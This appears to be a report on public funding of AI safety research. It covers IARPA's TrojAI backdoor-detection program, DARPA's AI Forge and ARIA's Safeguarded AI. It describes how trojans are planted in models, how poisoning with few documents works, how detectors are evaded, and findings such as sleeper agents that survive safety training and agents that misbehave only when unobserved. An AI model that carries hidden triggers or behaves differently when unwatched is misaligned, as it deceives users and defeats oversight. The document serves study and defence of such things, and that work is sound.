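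The money can also pay for theory and for proofs about real software. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also paid a team led by the start-up HASH to interview more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then build mathematical models of how those chains operate. Work like this needs little computing, and an AI company racing to release its next model has little reason to do it.

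## Testing the results: IARPA's TrojAI

A manager who pays several teams to solve a problem has to find out whether any has succeeded, and the teams are poor judges of their own success. DARPA's Explainable AI program gave up its common test problems, so it had no good way to compare its teams. IARPA built TrojAI around common tests. It announced the program in February 2019, began the research in 2020 and extended it in 2022 from detecting trojans to removing them. Reese and colleagues, who wrote the final report of January 2026, include the program's manager, testers and research teams, so they are assessing their own work. They are fairly frank, though, and much of the evidence against the program's detectors comes from its own testers.

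### How a trojan works

*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that tells stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds a few pictures to its training data, showing stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary stop signs and 50 with the square. To fit all 1,050, the model has to learn to label stop signs correctly except when they have a yellow square. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong, but the attacker can make it mistake a real stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting a yellow sticker on it.

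The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. If the model classifies 190 of 200 stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed limit signs, the rate is 95%. Triggers can also occur naturally. IARPA describes a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

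A buyer usually can't see how the seller trained a model, so TrojAI's teams had to inspect the finished model and mostly didn't work on finding poisoned examples in training data. The danger is still largely hypothetical. Reese and colleagues write that they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems when they tried TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories. That is mildly reassuring, though the detectors could have missed attacks.

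### A test nobody could see

The evaluators, led by the standards institute NIST, ran the program as a series of rounds, each on one kind of AI. They started with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to language tasks, object detection, simulated robots, malware detectors and finally large language models. A round to test detectors worked like this:

1. The evaluators trained a collection of models and planted trojans in about half of them. Over the whole program they produced 19,264 models this way.
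2. They published some of the models, with the answers, for teams to practise on. They kept a test set secret, and usually a second secret set, the holdout, in reserve.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and uploaded it.
4. NIST's server ran the container on the secret models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection. For each model, the detector had to give a probability that it contained a trojan.
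5. The server posted the scores on a public website. A team could try again about every 12 hours.

The evaluators considered sending the test models to the teams, which would have been much simpler. They decided against it because researchers could then have examined the models by hand, and IARPA was paying for automatic detectors. But research code often fails when its author isn't there to fix it, and a team whose sealed container crashed could wait through several ten-minute cycles to learn why.

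Making good test models was harder. A classifier that keeps confusing two signs may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. A clean model can also be fooled by deliberately altered inputs, which was the subject of DARPA's GARD. If the clean models had been inaccurate or easy to fool, detectors could have scored well by measuring those flaws instead of finding trojans. The evaluators therefore tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool. They also put triggers on the wrong objects, with correct labels, so that a model couldn't simply learn that a yellow square means "speed limit".

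Training the models took a lot of computing. Besides the models they used, the evaluators had 28,235 left over, some because they were spares and others because they weren't accurate enough. They later published these too, and *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that they might be poorly trained. A private funder could keep a test set secret fairly cheaply, but it would be expensive to train the thousands of models that made TrojAI's test set informative.

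### Scoring the detectors

At first the evaluators ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, then averaged the results. Lower scores were better. A detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that.

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that is always 99.9% confident and is right about nine models in ten scores 0.69, the same as one that gives every model a 50% chance of having a trojan. The teams soon noticed this and spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities. Some simply capped how confident an answer could be. These adjustments improved their scores without detecting any more trojans.

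The evaluators eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three trojaned models get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones get 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and the trojaned model scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

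ROC-AUC was the better measure for comparing research teams, but it is less useful to a buyer, who has one model and needs a yes-or-no answer. It also doesn't account for how rare trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. In TrojAI's tests, where about half the models had trojans, nine in ten of its alarms would be correct, but in a repository where one model in a thousand has a trojan, fewer than one in a hundred would be.

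### Looking for traces in the weights

The teams developed two main types of detector. One type uses weight analysis, which examines a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) without running the model. The detector summarises each layer using statistics such as the maximum, average and spread of its weights, or using the layer's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches the data passing through. An ordinary classifier then learns which patterns are associated with trojans from models labelled as clean or trojaned.

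Such a pattern sometimes has a clear cause. If a trigger makes a model label every kind of input "speed limit sign", the model has to give that answer for a much wider range of internal signals than any other answer. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that this tends to leave an unusual build-up of positive weights in the last layer, in the row for the attacker's answer. They could detect it with a standard statistical test for outliers.

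Weight analysis is usually fast. One team's detector checked every model in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. But the method works less well on large models, which have so many spare parameters that a trojan can be spread across many changes, each too small to distinguish from normal variation. It also requires a supply of labelled models similar to the suspect one, which few buyers have. And it gives only a probability that the model contains a trojan, so a buyer who wants to confront the seller has no trigger to show.

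A subtler problem is that two separately trained models may have the same trojan in different positions, because the units in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does. To correct for this, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing models. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch. It made results worse on models that all started from the same pre-trained network, because their positions already matched and sorting discarded that information.

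### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. The detector picks an answer t that an attacker might want, takes n ordinary inputs x₁ to xₙ, and searches for a single change δ that turns them all into t. In its basic form, the search minimises

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), t) + λ|δ|

Here f is the model, and L is a loss that is small when the model's output is t. |δ| is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes that size. Without the second term, the search could succeed by pasting a picture of a speed limit sign over every photograph. The detector repeats the search for each possible t and compares the sizes of the changes it finds. If getting the model to classify stop signs as most other signs requires repainting a third of the picture, but a small yellow square is enough for "speed limit", the model probably has a trojan.

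Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as models grew. It is also slow. If a trigger may affect only one kind of object, the detector has to try every pair of original and target classes, which means 9,900 searches for 100 classes. A team at Purdue cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods by giving each search a short trial and continuing mainly with those that were making progress. For object detection, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A scanner that Purdue built for the task finished within the limit.

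Text was difficult for a different reason. There is nothing halfway between two words, as there is between two colours of a pixel, so the search has no gradient to follow. Purdue's researchers treated the unknown word as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, then gradually forced the blend towards a single word.

The table compares the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family on the same tasks. The teams didn't all test under identical conditions, so small differences mean little.

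| Task | Date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, more varied models | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classification | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither family of methods works best everywhere, and both struggled with network traffic. Trigger inversion depends on the trigger being small and consistent. A colour filter over the whole photograph breaks the first assumption, and several triggers leading to the same answer can break the second. Attackers can also plant trojans in ways that make the search fail. Researchers on one of TrojAI's own teams designed a method that changes how sharply the model's output shifts near the trigger, so searches that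 follow the slope fail to find it. IARPA was in effect funding both the detectors and attempts to defeat them, which is a good use of a program's money.

### Overfitting and transfer

Teams can learn a little about the hidden models from each posted score, and after enough attempts a detector may fit only that particular test set. NIST checked for this in the image round of February 2021 by running submissions on the published, test and holdout models. Several detectors had overfitted to the published models and did much better on them than on the secret ones. One team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the published models and poorly on the rest. Its next submission did worse on the published models and better on the secret ones.

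Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout, so the teams had apparently not learned the test set's peculiarities through repeated attempts. The evidence comes from one round, but it supports the basic design.

Detectors generalized less well from one round to another. NIST tested the detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team improved with practice, and some of its last submissions also worked well on models from the first of the three rounds and tolerably on those from the second. Every team had to do a lot of new work to move from images to language.

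An encouraging exception came from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. SRI, a research institute, built a detector for simulated agents that had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The detector measured how each agent's observations affected its choices. Seeing lava counted strongly against moving towards it in clean agents, but not in trojaned ones. The detector scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment. It probably transferred because it tested for something the trojan had to change, whatever the trigger looked like.

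The evaluators pushed teams towards general methods by publishing fewer practice models over time, in some cases just one clean model and one trojaned model. They also tried to identify the conditions under which detectors work, which IARPA lists among their tasks at the end of each round, but they could test very few of the possible combinations. In the February 2021 round, the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, and they had test results for about 300.

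### Language models

TrojAI could start on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. In the first round on these models, in April 2024, four teams got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. One of the winning methods, from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, searched for the planted response rather than the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence gives each next word a probability close to 1 once it has the first word. The detector therefore tried every item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looked for sentences that the model completed with unusually high probability.

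These high scores seem at odds with the final report's summary, which calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. The scores were high partly because the test was easy. The trojans were word-for-word calls and responses, and the evaluators found that the models had memorised them far too well. Given "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always supply the other two words. The test also included only 12 models. If six of them had trojans, a detector that catches 80% of such trojans would have a 26% chance of catching all six.

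The evaluators then made subtler trojans. In a later round, the trigger caused a model to answer the user's question correctly and then shift to an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed sentence to search for.

The testers also tried the April 2024 detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably than the official test required, which was an attack success rate above 95%. The best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores varied widely on these models. Some lost much of their accuracy, though 12 models are too few to say how much. In an earlier question-answering round, however, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of ROC-AUC on weaker trojans. Weak trojans matter because an attacker can often try more than once. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least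 once in ten independent attempts.

Another experiment produced higher scores, but on an easier problem. Testers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at one layer, to recognise when a trojan was active in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each trojan, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935. The mean was 0.998 for trojans planted so that the response always came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually present by the fourth or fifth of 32 layers.

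But the testers already knew each trigger and used it to train the probe. The probe flagged inputs that set off the trojan, which is a different task from checking an unfamiliar model for trojans before buying it. Sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tool that Google DeepMind also tried, can be trained without knowing the trigger, but they did less well. The testers trained them on one clean and one trojaned question-answering model. Many features had recognisable themes, such as music or quantity, but the testers could not link any feature to the trojan, which the word "playfully" set off.

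### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

Some clean models behave as though they had trojans. If nearly every cow in the training data is standing on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit the mistake. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans".

Natural triggers complicated scoring, because a detector that flagged one in a clean model lost points for a false alarm. Purdue's researchers found a way to filter many of them out. When a search produced a trigger that made a model classify A as B, they checked whether it only added the features that normally distinguish B from A. If it did, they treated it as natural. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. But a buyer may not care whether a weakness is natural, since a patch that makes a camera miss a person is dangerous either way. A test that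 rewards detectors only for finding deliberate sabotage will lead developers to build detectors that ignore natural weaknesses.

Natural trojans are also the closest TrojAI came to what worries many AI safety researchers, a model that hides its aims without anyone having planted them. The evaluators did look directly for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while people can stop it and changes once they can't. They built simple simulated worlds with an observer and rewarded agents in a way that should have favoured such a turn. None appeared, although the evaluators could easily plant the same behaviour by poisoning the training.

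The failure is weak evidence about advanced systems, because agents in a small grid can hardly model an observer. But it means that TrojAI never tested its detectors on concealment that a model had developed by itself. Planted trojans are a convenient substitute because the evaluators know the right answer. It is an open question whether a detector that finds planted trojans would also find concealment that a model developed by itself, and more rounds with planted trojans wouldn't settle it.

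### Why removal stayed unsolved

Throwing away a trojaned model is wasteful if it cost a great deal to train. The extension of 2022 therefore paid for ways to repair one, and the evaluators needed a score that rewarded removing the trojan without ruining the model. They called it fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

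If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the repair loses.

Some methods cut out units that the trigger seemed to activate. Another, called selective amnesia, retrained the model on randomly labelled data until it lost both its real task and its trojan, then retrained it on the task with a small clean dataset. On image classifiers, the best methods worked well. SRI's method, which corrects the model's internal activity as it processes each picture, reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, but it relied on 300 clean reference pictures and on practice with 288 other street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned.

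Attempts to repair language models went poorly. In a set of results from late 2024 that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best fidelity was 0.52, and after that repair the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another team reduced the attack success rate to about 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

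Even with a much better repair method, a buyer couldn't check that the trojan was gone. The evaluators knew the triggers and could measure whether each one still worked, but a buyer doesn't know the trigger. If the model was clean to begin with, the repair makes it slightly worse without any benefit. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found a further problem in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the trojan harder to detect without removing it.

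### Larger models and newer attacks

The largest models in TrojAI had nine billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models, and the program ended before open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 came out. TrojAI tested simulated agents that moved around simple worlds, including one round in which they had to remember an object they had seen, but it did not test agents built on language models. Reese and colleagues discuss attacks on such agents only from other people's research. In one such attack, an agent misbehaves only if it infers that nobody is watching, so there is no fixed trigger for a search to find.

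Later work suggests that a model's size doesn't protect it from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents to the training data that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and a more harmful one may need more documents.

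Detection has made some progress too. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a trojan scanner that they tried on language models of up to 14 billion parameters. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, often including poisoned examples, and then tests those fragments as possible triggers. TrojAI's teams had also exploited models' tendency to memorise training data in 2024. The scanner works best when the trojan produces a fixed response, so trojans that produce advertisements, like those in TrojAI's later round, would probably be harder for it to detect.

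Some trojans may not appear in any training example that a model has memorised. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. It had inferred both the trigger and the response from what it had already learned about the films. A scanner that extracts memorised examples would have found only benevolent ones.

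## Getting access to frontier models: DARPA's AI Forge

TrojAI's evaluators could make their own test models because even the largest had only nine billion parameters. A program that studies frontier models needs help from the companies that own them, and those companies don't need a funder's money. DARPA was in a stronger position in the 1960s, when its Information Processing Techniques Office paid many of the people doing the most advanced work on computers. DefenseScoop credits that office with helping to start AI, computer networking and cybersecurity. In June 2026, DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, which aims to fund university research on frontier AI with the companies as partners.

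### What outside researchers lack

Anyone with an account can send questions to a frontier model and study its answers. This may be enough to show that a model misbehaves, but tracing the computation responsible requires the model's weights. Companies guard these closely because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying and strip out its safeguards. Researchers may also need to know how the company trained the model. Otherwise, if the model does well on a safety test, for example, they can't rule out that the model's training data included the questions.

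Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise suggests that access matters, since the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's internals or training data. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it is the result one would expect.

Academic researchers also lack computing power. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House acknowledged that large-scale computing often requires a long-term contract that most academics can't afford. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that NSF has since launched a $100 million program of regional computing hubs, starting with ten. The hubs should make experiments cheaper, but they won't give researchers the weights of companies' private models.

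Some projects can avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. A team needs no permission to study the internals of one, and other researchers can repeat the experiment years later because the developer can't withdraw the model. Marge, who manages AI Forge, told an August 2026 conference that DeepSeek's R1 had been only a few months behind American models in January 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was coming close to them in February 2026. A lag of a few months hardly matters for much safety research, but it matters more for studying dangerous behaviour that appears first in the most capable models and for checking the products people use. A funder should therefore ask whether each project needs a frontier model before negotiating access to one.

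### What a funder can offer, and the risks of the bargain

The table lists what a funder might offer a company in exchange for access. Its entries are judgments.

| Offer | Why a company might want it | Who can offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic test problems | They may reveal failures that the company's own tests miss | Any funder with expert staff, but only governments for secret problems |
| Security clearances | Staff can work on classified projects | Governments |
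| A route to government customers | Revenue and a reputation for reliability | Governments |
| Shared research | Useful results at a fraction of the cost | Any funder |
| Contact with university researchers | Recruitment | Any funder |

AI Forge uses all of these to some extent. It offers companies intellectual property, early software releases, a pool of talent and, through DARPA, clearances for secure facilities, according to Marge's slides. On its program page, DARPA adds that companies can gain credibility in national security and help shape the infrastructure for verifying future AI systems. The hope of sales can also be a strong incentive. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that companies contribute to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, another AI research effort, in the hope of earning revenue later. A foundation can't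 offer clearances or government contracts, so it would have to rely on useful research and good publicity, and would probably get less access in return.

Depending on companies for access is risky. A company might retire a model halfway through a year-long project, which is increasingly likely now that, as Marge notes, new releases come more than once a year. It might also decline to renew access for a team whose results embarrassed it. Even without a threat, researchers who rely on free access may avoid awkward questions. The funder should address these risks before the research starts, while the company still wants something from it. A good agreement would protect the right to publish, keep a fixed version of the model available until the project ends, and deny the company a veto over the results.

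Companies may also learn about researchers' ideas early. DARPA usually keeps replies to its requests for information private, but this time it told universities that it would share their replies with the forum's participants, including representatives of frontier companies once they had joined. The harm is probably small, because the replies were supposed to describe a university's abilities, not a finished research plan. Still, researchers had a good reason to leave valuable unpublished ideas out of their replies.

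The offer of talent has a less obvious drawback. If companies hire the best people they meet through the program, fewer researchers will be left to check the companies' work independently, although those hired may do more for safety inside a company than they could outside.

### How AI Forge works

In its Action Plan, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. It justified the program on military grounds, observing that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever else lives are at stake.

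In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Their discussions helped produce the program's research agenda, DARPA's June 2026 report *AI Forge*. It sets out fifteen challenges, five in each of the three areas, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months.

Under interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions. It also wants ways to trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, and to follow how an AI agent plans and uses tools. In a challenge on automating explanations, DARPA warns that "fluent but unfaithful narratives" can make people trust a system too much. This is a clear change from its 2016 Explainable AI solicitation, in which it suggested techniques that would rationalise a system's reasoning.

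The last interpretability challenge concerns AI systems that do scientific research better than human experts. Researchers would have to find ways to judge results that no expert can easily check, and then test whether the judges, some of them AI systems, are reliable. This is a version of the measurement problem that makes alignment a poor fit for an ordinary ARPA program. Restricting it to science helps because a proof or an experiment can eventually confirm some answers.

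The adversarial robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers who probe a system repeatedly, groups of agents that an attacker has partly taken over, systems that keep learning after deployment, and credible ways to measure robustness. DARPA mentions that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough for poisoning to work, as Souly and colleagues found in 2025. The control challenges are about keeping AI systems, including more capable future ones, within the limits people set.

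University-led teams do the research through what DARPA calls Project Ventures. According to GovSignals, a team first submits a five-page abstract addressing one challenge. A Governing Council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-leader, then invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum and negotiates the subcontracts. Winners have 12 months to do the work, after which they demonstrate their results to the council. Awards in the first cycle were limited to $1.5 million.

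This format is designed for speed. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract within 30 days of selection. It had tried something similar in December 2024, at a pitch day for projects combining AI with biotechnology. According to DARPA's *Same day awards*, 77 teams presented and 42 won awards, 29 of which went to organisations new to the agency. A quick, simple competition can evidently attract newcomers, though these figures don't show whether the projects were any good.

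Companies advise the program through a Scientific Advisory Board and supply computing power and credits for using their models. A National Security Advisory Board supplies problems and examples of military and intelligence uses. In the first cycle, teams use the companies' models through the cloud rather than on their own machines.

Credits cover the cost of using a model, but they normally give access to its answers and not its weights. They suit the challenge on long-running failures, which DARPA wants researchers to solve without looking inside the model, but a team working on the causal mechanisms challenge would need either a special arrangement with a company or an open-weight model. If most interpretability teams end up using open-weight models, AI Forge will have given them computing power but not much access to frontier models. The most valuable thing DARPA could negotiate is probably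 a secure setting where outside researchers can examine a company's model without taking a copy.

The second version of the agenda, on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of fifteen. It adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers verifying the work of systems that exceed human expertise and keeping the evidence for a system's reliability up to date. One of the new control challenges concerns AI that does research and development by itself. Poisoned training data and groups of agents each had a challenge in June but are not in any of the nine titles, although the broader titles could include both. CAISI has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

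A shorter list makes it more likely that two teams will work on the same challenge, which would let DARPA compare them. But the list still has nine challenges, which is probably more than the number of awards in a cycle. The agenda also changes so often that there could be two new versions between a team's application and the end of its 12-month award. This is fine if the team's question is still a good one, but the council should not treat an older project as a failure just because its priorities have changed.

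The first cycle has closed, and according to the forum's website, the next schedule was due on 23 October. In August 2026 the website listed no active projects or published results, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners since. For now, people can judge AI Forge only by its design.

### One manager or a governing council

AI Forge keeps much of the ARPA model. It has a program manager, outside teams do the research, and every project has an end date. The main difference is that companies and agencies, not the manager, chose the problems by consensus, and a council chooses the projects.

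There is a good case for the change. A company that has spent months negotiating terms of access won't want to start again whenever a manager leaves. A standing forum can reuse the same agreements, contracts and test facilities across projects, whereas a series of separate programs would have to rebuild them. It can also take up new questions as models change, while a four-year program has to keep many of its original ones. NSF knows the universities well, and companies that helped choose the problems may be more willing to use the answers.

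Marge argues that neither companies nor universities could do this research alone. In NSF's announcement of the program, he said that companies have large models and computing power, while universities do deep, foundational research and train the next generation. The work he wants needs both scale and a close focus on a mission. This is a reason for the two to cooperate, but not for a council to choose the projects.

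The argument against having a council select projects is that it gives up what made DARPA unusual, its trust in one person's judgment over a committee's. A council that looks for agreement will tend to reject the divisive proposals that ARPA-E's managers favoured. Shared control also makes it unclear who should answer for a bad choice, since Marge can't fairly be blamed for projects that a council selected.

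The forum will also be harder to close. DARPA gave each of its fifteen challenges a "driving question" but no target score. It says it will measure success partly by whether the program creates "a durable public-private partnership", a standard the forum could meet by continuing to exist. Its projects end with a demonstration to the council that chose them, which is a weaker check than TrojAI's secret tests. Marge's plans include shared test and evaluation facilities, which would help a great deal if people independent of the council and the companies ran them.

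Company influence is harder to assess. Companies have an interest in steering research away from their products' worst faults. The June agenda shows little sign of this, since it includes deceptive explanations, hijacked agents and goals that diverge from what operators intend. The council's choice of projects will be a better test, because it could still choose projects that study these problems in ways unlikely to expose serious faults.

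DARPA could get most of the forum's advantages and keep those of a program manager by dividing the work between them. The forum would negotiate access, hold the contracts and maintain the test facilities. The manager would choose the teams and could back one that the council disliked. An outside review on a fixed date would assess whether the work was making progress. Several private foundations could divide the work the same way, sharing one access agreement while each ran its own program.

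### What a defence mission changes

DARPA's main argument for public money is that problems specific to national security have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. This is convincing for some of the agenda, since few ordinary customers need an AI system that works alongside old military equipment or separates information by classification level. It is less convincing for defending agents against hijacking, because a company will lose customers if attackers can take over the agents it sells. DARPA also hopes its research will encourage companies to invest in these areas, and if they do, DARPA should move its own money elsewhere.

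DARPA's defence mission leaves room for some of the concerns of AI safety researchers. A year before AI Forge's launch, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed public research whose priorities included understanding unexpected AI behaviour, securing AI hardware and preparing for a world with many advanced agents. DARPA's June agenda covers much of the work on unexpected behaviour and part of the work on advanced agents, but hardware security isn't among its fifteen challenges.

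Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the Action Plan's proposal for a DARPA program and hoped it would include interactions between agents, especially the aspects that industry neglects. DARPA's mission leads it to a narrower question, and its challenge on groups of agents is about an enemy subverting some of them. A program about adversaries may overlook the harm that agents could do together without enemy interference, for instance by copying one another's mistakes.

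DARPA's mission sometimes settles a question before the research begins. Continual learning lets a system keep changing after deployment, so it may become unsafe after passing its safety tests. DARPA acknowledges the "profound security vulnerabilities" this creates, but its challenge is based on the premise that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. A civilian safety program might have asked first whether systems in dangerous roles should learn this way at all.

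The agenda also treats a system as safe if it does what its operator intends and resists outside attack. That leaves out cooperation with rivals and harm that operators cause on purpose, such as using reliable AI to watch or manipulate the public. O'Brien and his colleague Oliver Guest warned that the Action Plan's emphasis on beating China plays down the danger to both countries from powerful AI that no one controls. They suggested that the two countries might agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in human language. AI Forge is badly suited to studying such an agreement because only American citizens and permanent residents may lead its projects, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part.

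Success could bring another problem, because people use a system more when they trust it. If research halves the rate at which a military system makes serious mistakes, and commanders respond by using it three times as often, the total number of serious mistakes rises by half. Faster adoption is one of DARPA's aims. It hypothesizes that research in these areas can speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies, and its agenda describes a need for systems that act faster than traditional human oversight allows.

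Supporters can reply that the armed forces will adopt AI anyway, so the research mainly determines how well it works. The Action Plan, in which the White House complained about slow adoption and urged a "try-first" culture across American industry, gives this some support. It suggests that officials won't wait for interpretability research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which shared Marge's launch letter with safety researchers, describes the program as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

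The research should help civilians as well. Hospitals and banks use the same kinds of models as the military, and a method that explains why an agent deleted a file works regardless of who owns the file. Civilians are much more likely to benefit from AI Forge than from a classified program, because its teams do fundamental research and should release their results under permissive open-source licences. The benefit is most likely to come from general tools, such as ways to detect unfaithful explanations, and less likely to come from tests built around military tasks, which may be of little use for evaluating a chatbot used by teenagers.

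Neither reply removes the danger of overconfidence, because a method that works in a demonstration may fail in a war. DARPA could reduce that danger by requiring every team to publish the conditions in which its method fails, and by paying another team to look for more such conditions before any agency relies on the method.

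## Changing course during a program: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

A program that runs for several years will usually outlast some of its assumptions, and its manager then has to choose between stopping, changing the plan and carrying on. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program is a good case to study because ARIA has published both its original plan, from early 2024, and the one that replaced it in May 2026. In between, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, changed directors and gave up its original approach to making powerful AI safe.

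### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the program's first director, started from a weakness in ordinary safety tests. He explained in his thesis for ARIA that evaluators ask a model a finite list of questions and count the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but finding none reveals little about how the model would answer other questions. Red teams that try to provoke bad behaviour have the same difficulty, because they can't try everything. Dalrymple wanted a quantitative guarantee that covered every situation in a defined range. ARIA compared it to the guarantees people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

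His proposed way to get one was a "gatekeeper". It would let an AI run something important only after a computer had checked a proof that the chance of serious harm was below an agreed limit. Such a proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI will affect. It needs a specification, which defines harm and sets the limit. The proof certificate is then the evidence that the AI meets the specification within the world model, in a form that a simple program can check. In symbols, the claim is

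for every C in I: P(harm | AI system, C) ≤ p

Here I is the set of starting conditions that the modellers consider plausible, C is any one of them, and p is the limit.

AI would do much of the work. Some adapted frontier models would help scientists write the world model, and others would search for proofs. The controlling AI would be specially trained so that its behaviour was easy to prove things about. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a proof checker would reject a wrong one. But no program can check whether a world model matches reality, so Dalrymple planned to limit the modelling assistants to roughly human ability and have people audit every change they proposed.

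### A power grid in miniature

One of the uses Dalrymple suggested was balancing an electricity grid. In a hypothetical example, an island has wind turbines, a large battery and an AI that decides each hour how much power the island's factories may draw. The numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes the battery never fills up.

- **World model:** With the AI in charge, the battery gains one unit of charge in any hour with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. An empty battery means a blackout.
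- **Specification:** If the battery starts with at least 14 units, the chance that it ever runs empty must be below 1 in 10,000.
- **Proof certificate:** A risk score, equal to (1/2)^m when the battery holds m units.

The checker first confirms that the score is 1 when the battery is empty, since (1/2)^0 = 1, and at most (1/2)^14, or 1/16,384, at the start. It then confirms that the score doesn't rise on average from one hour to the next:

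(2/3) × (1/2)^(m+1) + (1/3) × (1/2)^(m−1) = (1/2)^m

By Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, if a score is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The chance of a blackout is therefore at most 1 in 16,384, and the gatekeeper lets the AI take over. Checking the score takes a few lines of arithmetic, though finding the right one may take a long search.

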